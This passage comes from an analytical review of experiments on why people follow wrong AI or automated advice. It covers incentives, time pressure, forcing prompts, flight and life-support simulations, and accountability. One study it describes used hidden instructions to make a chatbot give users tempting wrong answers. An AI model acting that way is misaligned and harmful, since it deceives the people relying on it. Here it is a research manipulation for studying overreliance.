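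A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to use because its results contradict the first. It puts the accuracy of the assumptions group at 33 percent, the lowest of the four groups, although the unadjusted results put it highest. The model most likely predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, subtracting its figures from 100 percent gives accuracies of 67 percent for the assumptions group, 58 percent for the group that did both exercises, 48 percent for the control group and 42 percent for the group that considered failures, which restores the original order. The assumptions group would then have done significantly better than the control group in one of the model's tests (p = 0.002), but another comparison of the same two groups was not significant (p = 0.33).

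The two prompts also differed in how much information they gave about the plan. In the prompt about assumptions, a language model had written out the assumption behind each step and a false alternative, and participants could choose between them or write their own. The questions about failure came from a fixed template and had no such analysis. People who looked for assumptions may therefore have done better partly because the analysis gave them information that made the plan easier to check. One interviewee, for example, realised from it that the AI had assumed access to information that the source material didn't contain.

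This could also explain why the more effective prompt did not feel like more work. Workload ratings for the tasks did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people rated the assumptions prompt as less mentally demanding than the two prompts combined. They found the combination more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

The researchers' interviews with 12 other participants, who thought aloud as they worked, give better evidence that such prompts make people check. Both prompts often led participants to go back to source material they had skipped or barely read. One participant complained that the questions about failure "interrupted my thought process". Forcing functions are meant to interrupt people, but they can also disrupt thinking that is already careful.

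Ghosh and colleagues say that the meal-planning experiment reduced overreliance by requiring people to consider why the AI might be wrong. None of the three designs in the meal-planning experiment required this, so Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is not a second test of the same procedure. Li and colleagues provide stronger support for guided reflection. According to *First Impressions* (2026), they found that combining it with AI explanations reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

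The control group in the writing experiment also did some of the judging that forcing is meant to produce. Its members rated each draft twice and commented on it, and the researchers had offered a bonus for good feedback. Someone using a chatbot at work does none of this before pasting a draft into an email. Another group that only accepted or rejected each draft would have shown how much the ratings and comments had already reduced overreliance.

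## Paying for accuracy and limiting time

Paying people for right answers makes careful work more rewarding, which tests the benefit side of the cost-benefit framework. Unlike a forcing function, which makes people stop and think, payment leaves that choice to them. If overreliance is a choice, people should follow fewer wrong AI answers when a right answer earns them more. They should follow more wrong answers under a time limit, because checking is harder to fit in.

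Explanations other than effort also make both predictions. In the checking inequality, a larger reward can also make up for a weak sense of responsibility. A time limit, like a harder maze, makes people less accurate on their own, which gives them a better reason to defer to the AI. But a result opposite to either prediction would count against the effort account, and the size of the change shows how much overreliance people can avoid when they have a reason to.

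The framework doesn't predict that money will eliminate overreliance. In the formal model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, people solve a problem themselves only if their chance of being right exceeds the AI's by a certain margin. The margin is the cost of the effort divided by the stakes (the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one). If the effort costs 3 cents, the margin is 30 percentage points when the stakes are 10 cents, 6 points at 50 cents and 1.5 points at $2. The margin reaches zero only if the work takes no effort.

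### Fifty cents instead of one

In the fourth maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people hard mazes, half of them with only the AI's suggestion and half with a highlighted path as well. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

People overrelied less when the bonus was larger, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95 percent interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is in log-odds, like the earlier estimates, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times higher with the small bonus. In that case, someone who would follow half of the wrong suggestions with a 1-cent bonus would follow about 28 percent of them with a 50-cent bonus (interval 19 to 40 percent).

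The highlighted path made a bigger difference than the money, changing the odds by a factor of about 12.

At 50 cents per correct maze, eight correct mazes would double the $4 base payment, but participants could earn most of the bonus without checking anything. The researchers had added one maze with a wrong suggestion to make the number even, so the AI was right on 12 of 16. Accepting every suggestion would earn an average of 37.5 cents per maze at the higher rate, and a perfect check would add only 12.5 cents. That equals less than 40 seconds of base pay, at 20 cents a minute. Anyone who needed a minute to solve a hard maze could reasonably have accepted the suggestion even at the larger bonus. At the smaller bonus, a perfect check would add less than one second of base pay.

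The preregistration did not specify that the bonuses would come in two blocks. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted each person to experience both bonuses because people judge gains and losses against a reference point. However, this may have exaggerated the effect. Someone whose bonus drops from 50 cents to 1 cent may stop trying, while someone who has only been offered 1 cent might carry on as usual. Participants could also guess from the change in pay what the researchers were looking for. Comparing only the first blocks would avoid most of these problems, provided that the instructions had not already mentioned both bonuses. But it would be imprecise, because each person probably saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus.

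In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly reduce overreliance among raters who had AI assistance, and it did not raise raters' overall accuracy with or without assistance. One possible reason is that extra effort didn't help. *When Thinking Pays Off* reviews research on crowd work by Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort produces better results, so a bonus wouldn't help people who have no effective way to check.

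*When Thinking Pays Off* also reports an experiment that paid people for working independently. Its 180 participants classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the AI was not confident about it. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80.

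The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The bonus available on every image led people to pursue the extra payment, which made them less accurate. The way a payment is divided can therefore matter even when the maximum stays the same. Because the bonuses rewarded people for doing the work themselves, we can't tell from these results what happens when a right answer becomes more valuable.

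### Wrong advice and the option to decline

Most experiments on overreliance require participants to answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Some could consult a chatbot that used the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions, so the chatbot almost always made up an answer.

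They did this because following good advice is sensible, which makes it hard to tell careless reliance from reasonable delegation. After the first experiment, they replaced the live chatbot with three recorded replies per question. Participants chose whether to ask for advice in every experiment except the last, where the advice appeared automatically.

In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined and the share they answered correctly.

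| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

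With a chatbot available, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer answers right. Two of the 18 recorded replies contained an answer the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11 percent. People with AI and no stakes scored 7 to 11 percent, no better than if they had copied every reply.

The stakes made people rely on the chatbot less. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3. Their accuracy also rose. In Experiments 3 and 4, the stakes did not make people without AI more accurate, so trying harder to remember a film seems to have made little difference, and so the improvement among people with AI probably came from ignoring more of the bad advice. That improvement closed a little over a third of the accuracy gap between people with and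 without AI in Experiments 3 and 4, but less than a tenth in Experiment 2.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining. They found no sign of this and concluded that AI and stakes acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. In Experiment 3, the stakes raised declining by similar amounts, 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. In relative terms, declining rose by about a quarter without AI and more than quadrupled with it.

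### What answering cost

Because the researchers counted correct answers as a share of all six questions, including those that people declined, the share of wrong answers is whatever remains. With AI and stakes in Experiment 3, people got 16.0 percent right, declined 7.8 percent and got 76.2 percent wrong. Their average result per question was therefore

0.160 × 10 − 0.762 × 10 = −6.0 cents

The same calculation gives a loss of 6.4 cents per question in both Experiments 2 and 4. People without AI lost about 1.2 cents in Experiment 2 and less than 1 cent in the other two. Anyone could have avoided a loss by leaving every answer blank.

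Effort alone does not easily explain this result. Leaving a box blank takes less work than asking a chatbot, reading its reply and typing an answer. If people only wanted to avoid work, access to a chatbot should not have made them decline less often. In Experiments 1 to 3, they did a little extra work to get an answer they were free not to give. They almost never left a box blank, even when no money was at stake and there was no penalty for doing so.

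A defender of the cost-benefit version can reply that people weigh effort against benefits, and that having an answer is a benefit. Crowd workers may worry that leaving blanks looks careless, or may enjoy answering. The chatbot made it easy to give an answer but no easier to check one, since participants still had to remember the scene or look for it elsewhere. On this view, people accepted the chatbot's answer because checking it was too much trouble.

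This reply explains the experiments without stakes better than those with them. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, people gain on average by answering only if their chance of being right is above 50 percent. So for the experiments with stakes, the defender also has to assume that people thought the chatbot was probably right.

People using AI apparently thought they were likely to be right. In Experiment 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With stakes, the average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. If 73.5 means a 73.5 percent chance of being right, people with AI expected to gain 4.7 cents per question. They actually lost 6.4 cents. Answering made sense given their confidence, but they were badly overconfident. They gave these ratings after each answer, though, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

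The cost-benefit framework still holds, but only if people had an inflated belief in the AI's accuracy, which is the milder form of the authority account. Effort may explain why they didn't correct that belief. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three leading chatbots, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such systems could therefore reasonably have expected good advice about films, and nothing in the experiment indicated otherwise.

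The size of the stakes is also hard to judge. Marcoccia and colleagues call them modest, but the base payment was only 30 pence, so 10 cents per question was a large share of what participants could earn. Six wrong answers would have cost 60 cents, more than the base payment. Some participants may have doubted that the researchers would collect such a loss.

Nearly all of the advice was wrong, so these experiments can't show whether the stakes improved discrimination or just made people more sceptical.

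### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a mix of right and wrong AI advice. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces a person's own reasoning. Their three preregistered experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people in total.

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen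 at random, with a short explanation.

In Study 1, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Counting all puzzles, whether or not they consulted it, people with a chatbot solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong.

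The 80 percent overreliance rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and people consulted it on 53 percent of the puzzles. If it affected answers only when people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still a serious effect.

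### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as a comparison. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had no limit. If effort and time explain overreliance, those with the time limit should have followed wrong advice more often.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
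| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit clearly made the puzzles harder, but people did not consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong answers. This counts against the effort account, though the test was confounded. Asking a chatbot and reading its reply also take time, so the limit made it harder to rely on the AI as well as to check it. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. If they also counted it as advice not followed, the limit would have lowered both following rates regardless of how people judged the advice.

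Their pooled analysis of all three studies covers puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected that answer and found the right one only 6 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 14 percent of the time, about 8 points more than without the limit. They followed the wrong answer the remaining 80 percent of the time. This is higher than the 72 percent in Study 2, perhaps because the analyses treat unanswered puzzles differently.

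On these figures, time pressure raised overreliance by about 4 points. It had a larger effect on people's ability to find the right answer once they had rejected the wrong one, which got worse. Shaw and Nave estimate that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following wrong advice instead of correcting it, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be very small.

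A better test would show everyone the advice immediately and vary only the time left to check it. The experimenter would also need to know how accurate people are without the AI under each time limit. If a limit lowers their accuracy to 33 percent while the AI's stays at 50 percent, they have more reason to defer than they would without the limit.

Outside the laboratory, people may not have time for even a simple check. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research in which clinicians had no time to study an AI's explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Reading one validation study takes far less time than checking every recommendation, though a validated tool can still be wrong about a particular patient.

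### Twenty cents and feedback

In Study 3, 450 people solved the puzzles online. A control group received no bonus and did not learn whether their answers were right. The others earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Control | Incentives and feedback |
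|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Overreliance fell by 22 percentage points, and people followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they had not simply become more sceptical. The cost-benefit framework predicts this result when people check more and their checks are reliable.

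Shaw and Nave combined the incentives with feedback, however, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. Feedback gives people information as well as a reason to try. Someone who follows the chatbot and learns that the answer was wrong has reason to trust it less on the next puzzle, even if they don't care about the bonus. They also learn that the puzzles are trickier than they look. Separating these effects would require four groups: one with incentives, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither.

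Without AI, people's accuracy on the comparison puzzle rose by 22 points, as much as overreliance fell, which suggests that they became better at the puzzles in general. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group (from 42.4 to 30.7 percent) and by about 19 points with incentives and feedback (from 64.2 to 45.5 percent). The difference between those two falls could easily be chance, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback protected people from bad advice beyond helping them solve more puzzles.

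An effort account can easily explain this, because solving the puzzle is the best way to check the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave interpret their results differently, as a "reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving". They argue that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so feel no need to think further. But they measure cognitive surrender by whether someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. Both accounts are meant to explain that behaviour, so a high rate can't favour either one.

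Their questionnaires support a role for both effort and trust. In the pooled analysis, people who enjoyed thinking more, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to follow wrong advice instead of correcting it. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following it. As in *The Decision to Verify*, though, participants rated their trust only after using the chatbot.

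### Whether the incentives were large enough

Incentives reduced overreliance in the maze study. Incentives combined with feedback also reduced it in Shaw and Nave's third study, but participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants still asked for advice on at least three quarters of the questions and rarely declined.

The remaining overreliance doesn't have to be a different kind, because none of these experiments made a check worth much. The table shows what a perfect check would have been worth to someone who believed the AI was right 80 percent of the time.

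| Experiment | Payment for a right answer | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| Maze study, small bonus | 1 cent | 0.2 cents |
| Maze study, large bonus | 50 cents | 10 cents |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents, with a 10-cent penalty for a wrong answer | 2 cents if it only reveals the error, 4 cents if it also gives the right answer |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 20 cents and a lottery entry | 4 cents, plus the value of the lottery entry |

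Someone willing to give up 5 cents to avoid thinking hard about a film or a puzzle would not have checked the AI's answers to earn the money in either of the last two experiments, unless the lottery mattered to them. Effort could therefore explain the remaining overreliance, but so could an inflated belief in the AI's accuracy, which makes checking seem even less worthwhile.

A stronger test would assign each participant one of several bonuses, such as 10 cents, 50 cents, $2 or $10. It would also measure how accurate people think the AI is and, as a baseline, how often people working without the AI at each bonus give the same wrong answers as the AI. If effort is the main cause, overreliance should keep falling towards the baseline as the bonus rises. If it levels off well above the baseline, even though people can check the answers and know how often the AI is wrong, saving effort is unlikely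 to explain the remaining overreliance.

Such an experiment would still leave out some reasons people are careful at work. A doctor or an accountant may have to explain a mistake to someone else, and requiring participants to do the same can raise the stakes without a larger bonus.

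## Following wrong advice with the contrary evidence in view

Experimenters can make checking worth the effort by offering a larger bonus, or by showing people the evidence against the advice before they decide, which removes most of the effort. In the second case, the effort account can explain little of the remaining overreliance. People who know what the evidence shows and still follow the wrong advice are therefore probably discounting the evidence, as in the second form of the authority account.

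This test works only if the contrary evidence takes almost no effort to consult and the person has taken it in. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite being aware of that evidence. The test is meant to detect the strong kind.

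### Four wrong messages out of six

Skitka's flight simulation comes close to this test. Forty of the 80 students had an automated aid, and the other 40 watched the gauges and a map without it. Each student completed eight flights of just over eight minutes, which together included 100 events that needed a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. All 40 students with the aid remembered afterwards that the other instruments were always accurate.

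On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an overreliance rate of 65 percent. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, below the true figure of 94 percent, so an inflated belief in its accuracy does not explain their overreliance.

The students either saw the correct readings and disregarded them, or never looked. Skitka didn't record where they looked, but another result suggests many had stopped looking. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Someone who no longer scans the gauges for problems may not check them to confirm a message either.

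Effort could still explain why the students didn't look at the gauges, since reading one took attention away from the moving target. The students took part for course credit, which gave them little reason to be accurate. Relying on the aid also worked fairly well. A student who obeyed every message and ignored everything else would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid averaged 89, and those without it averaged 84.

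Some details fit this explanation less well. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, as they should have if they were skipping the gauges to concentrate on the target. They also reported trying just as hard. Among students with the aid, those who found the task easier followed more wrong instructions, which suggests that overload was not the main problem. However, relying on the aid may have made the task feel easy.

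### Three scenarios with both sources on the page

Skitka wrote three scenarios to test whether people fail to look at other information or see it and disregard it. Each scenario presented the computer's message and the gauge readings equally prominently, and students read both before choosing what to do. They should still prefer the computer's messages if people give them too much weight, but not if people normally just fail to look at the other information.

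In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner. They heard a bang, the plane became hard to handle and they smelled smoke. The flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The plane had only two engines, so turning off the wrong one could have been disastrous.

After checking that the students understood what each source implied, Skitka asked them to choose an engine 18 times. Each time, the students read how often the computer was correct, how often the gauges were correct and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. The stated accuracy of each source was 50 percent, 80 percent or a higher figure, which Skitka's report gives as 90 percent in some places and 99 percent in others.

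A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students followed each source about half the time. But they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference.

Students' individual averages clustered around 0.33 and −0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. But the same pattern could come from how students chose when the two sources were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in another six, and the two were equal in the remaining six. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer when they were equal, would follow the computer 12 times and score 0.33.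 A student who did the same but chose the gauges in those six cases would score −0.33.

The other two scenarios also varied which source recommended taking action. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late at night in a new car. For half, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer found nothing wrong. The reliability levels were the same as before, and the neighbourhood where they would have to stop was either safe or dangerous.

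In the third scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear power plant. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor core was overheating, and the other source indicated that it was fine. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. If the core was overheating, failing to shut down the reactor would either release harmful radioactivity or pose no health risk. Each source was correct 80 or 90 percent of the time.

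The table shows the results. The percentages and rough 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70 | 0.01 | 50% (46 to 55%) |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 50% (43 to 56%) |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% (44 to 60%) |

None of the scenarios shows an overall preference for the computer, although the intervals are wide enough to include a small one. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges, rather than reading them and then discounting them. She found this encouraging, because displays and training can more easily draw attention to neglected information than change how people weigh information they already have.

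### A preference for doing something

Students' choices depended more on what a source recommended than on whether it was a computer. In the nuclear scenario, students chose a shutdown 68 percent of the time when the computer indicated one and 69 percent of the time when the gauges did. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when doing nothing could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood even when it was the less reliable source that reported a problem. They had no clear preference in a dangerous neighbourhood.

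Skitka calls this an action bias, but much of it may be reasonable. Suppose the gauges are right 80 percent of the time and indicate that the core is overheating, while the computer is right 90 percent of the time and indicates that it is not. If the chance of overheating was 50 percent beforehand and the two sources err independently, it is now about 31 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.26). Following the less reliable gauges and shutting down is then the better choice if a release of radioactivity would be more than about 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary power cut.

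This preference makes the 65 percent overreliance rate in the flight simulation harder to interpret. The aid's wrong messages always recommended pressing a button, while the correct instruments often implied that students should do nothing. Some students may have pressed the button because they thought a needless press was less serious than a missed emergency, not because they deferred to the aid or wanted to save effort. An experimenter can test this explanation by having half of the wrong messages recommend doing nothing.

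The scenarios are also a limited test of authority. Skitka stated each source's reliability in every question, which prevented students from overestimating the computer's accuracy and encouraged them to compare two numbers. The situations were imaginary, with no real stakes or time pressure. The gauges were machines too, so a student who trusted machines more than their own judgement had no reason to prefer the computer. Neither source was ever infallible, so students never had to choose between the computer and conclusive evidence.

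### People who opened the data and still followed

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded whether people had opened the contrary evidence during a demanding task. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged which ones each student opened.

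Checking a diagnosis took more work than glancing at one of Skitka's gauges. The students had to open two to four readings and compare them, and for the most complex faults they also had to test how the system responded to a control action. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

Of the 56 students in the first experiment, 42 had an aid and 14 worked without one. The researchers had trained them all to identify the faults and tested their knowledge. They also warned the students with an aid that it could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one.

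Eighteen of the 42 students (43 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't especially difficult to diagnose, since 13 of 14 students without an aid got it right. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed. An experimenter who counted opened readings as completed checks would conclude that these 11 had seen the evidence and deferred to the aid anyway.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who followed it spent their usual time on each reading. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading when the aid's earlier diagnoses were correct.

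This doesn't settle the question, because a person who sees a contradiction and immediately dismisses it would not slow down either. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 88 students, in which the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the important readings related to each other.

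*Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of this experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, counted students as discounting the contradictory information only if they had opened every necessary reading and could report that information, yet still followed the diagnosis. The table shows how many students met this standard.

| What the student did | Students |
|---|---|
| Rejected the wrong diagnosis | 77 |
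| Followed it without opening all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Followed it after opening them all, but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Followed it after opening them all, and reported the contradiction correctly | 1 |

Only one of the 88 students clearly followed advice while knowing they had evidence against it. That student couldn't give a clear reason.

The earlier formula for overreliance separates the three kinds of failure. If all 77 students who rejected the diagnosis did so because they had checked it, the checking rate, c, is 82 out of 88, or 93 percent. The share of checks that missed the error, m, is 4 out of 82, or 5 percent. Of the 78 students who detected the error, 1 followed the diagnosis anyway, so f is about 1 percent. Together, these rates give the observed overreliance rate of 12.5 percent.

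With so few cases, the true value of f could be as high as about 7 percent, still far below the 65 percent overreliance rate in Skitka's simulation. The result agrees with the maze condition that had obvious errors, where none of the 15 participants followed a wrong answer.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for what happened to the four students who couldn't report the readings. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The flow had been much lower than that.

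The students opened every necessary reading, so this differs from avoided checking. It also differs from deference, because they seem not to have known what the readings showed. Their clicks looked like a complete check, but the readings did not influence their decision.

Failure to understand the readings is a less likely explanation. The students had completed two practice sessions and passed a test in which they diagnosed faults without the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked, so the questions weren't especially hard.

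The three students who reported a normal flow may still have misremembered the reading. They answered after accepting the diagnosis, and may have inferred the reading from it. They may even have briefly noticed the low flow and dismissed it. An eye tracker could show whether they had looked at the number, but not whether they had understood it. It would help to ask some participants what a reading shows just before they decide, although the question might also make them pay more attention.

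Seeing the aid make a mistake seems to protect people from following its wrong advice later. Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. All 88 had heard the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing a mistake had an effect beyond that of the warning.

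The researchers followed two of the groups through a two-hour session, one that saw the aid fail early and one that did not. When the aid was right, students who had seen it fail opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92 percent. The first group's trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking just as thoroughly. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have shown this lasting change in behaviour.

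Checking took the same effort whether or not students had seen a failure, so differences in effort can't explain these results. The cost-benefit framework can still account for them, because seeing a failure lowers students' estimate of the chance that the aid is right (p in the earlier model) and so makes checking more worthwhile. But students who have seen a failure may also read more attentively because they know what a contradiction looks like, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

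Five of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with six of 44 after five correct ones. If attention simply faded as correct diagnoses accumulated, more students should have followed it after 20. But real operators may see thousands of correct recommendations before a wrong one, so a session of one or two hours is weak evidence of how attention changes over months.

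According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both novices and experts become complacent about automation, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

### The work of comparing two sources

A defender of the effort account can reply that checking takes effort even when the evidence is in view. A person who sees two conflicting sources still has to notice the conflict, decide which source is right and choose a response. Someone who wants to avoid that mental work may look at a reading without comparing it with the advice.

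The reply is strongest for the life-support task, where students had to compare several readings and remember which pattern belonged to which fault. When the aid was right, students in the first experiment completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest diagnoses, 93 percent for moderately complex ones and 91 percent for the most complex. This decline fits the effort account, but skipped steps don't explain why 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after completing every step.

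The time these students spent is also some evidence against this reply. When the diagnoses were correct, the students who later missed the error had spent as long on each reading as those who caught it, so they had not been obviously less careful. However, two people can look at a number for four seconds and put different amounts of thought into it.

The reply is weaker for Skitka's gauges, because the instructions had already told students which source to believe. A student who saw the conflict only had to remember a simple rule. Comparing two percentages in the scenarios took little more work, and most students did it. If even that comparison were too much effort, we would expect them to have ignored the stated reliabilities.

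In a study by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues describe, experienced pilots had to respond to ice on the aircraft, with aids that were sometimes wrong. When an aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than they did without one, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They could feel how the aircraft was behaving without looking anything up, but they had to interpret that feeling under time pressure, so the result could reflect deference, missed cues or difficulty working out what the cues meant.

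A computational model may help to separate these possibilities. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used one to estimate how far people detecting conflicts between aircraft treated an aid as an advisor, and how far the aid acted as a more autonomous trigger for their responses. People should still weigh the other evidence if they treat the aid as an advisor, whereas a trigger can produce the response without much weighing. As in the other studies, people made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without it.

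An experimenter could test the effort explanation more directly by keeping the contrary evidence on the screen and changing only how hard it is to interpret. One group might see three raw readings that together rule out the AI's diagnosis, while another sees the same readings with a note stating which diagnoses they rule out. Neither group should have a second task, and some of the wrong advice should recommend doing nothing. If overreliance comes from the effort of comparing sources, it should be much lower in the group with the note.

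If overreliance persists with the note, the experimenter needs to find out whether people took the note in. Stopping the task to ask what the note said would separate those who missed it from those who knew and followed the AI anyway. The experimenter should ask each person only once, because people who expect the question will read more carefully. Studying deference therefore takes many participants. If 5 percent of people would follow advice they know to be wrong, an experimenter needs 59 people who have taken in the evidence to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one do so.

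## Holding people accountable for the decision

People seem to accept most wrong advice because they don't look at the contrary evidence, or look without taking it in. According to the responsibility account, they take less care because they feel the AI is partly responsible for the outcome. Researchers have tested this by making people accountable for their decisions, with mixed results. Students who were held accountable made fewer errors in a flight simulation, but assigned accountability made no significant difference for professional pilots or people choosing job applicants.

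### How experimenters make people accountable

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to someone else. A recruiter is responsible for choosing good candidates, and accountable to a manager who asks why she turned one down. The responsibility account depends on something slightly different, the share of the outcome that a person feels is theirs (r in the earlier model). Experimenters can't set r directly, so they change something that ought to affect it.

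The most common method is to tell people they will have to justify their choices. According to research that Wilkins reviews, this works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Someone who knows their manager likes the AI may find it easier to defend following its advice than overruling it. A second method is to tell people that the decision is theirs and not the AI's, though they may already believe that. A third is to have people work alone or in pairs, since people who share a task often put in less effort.

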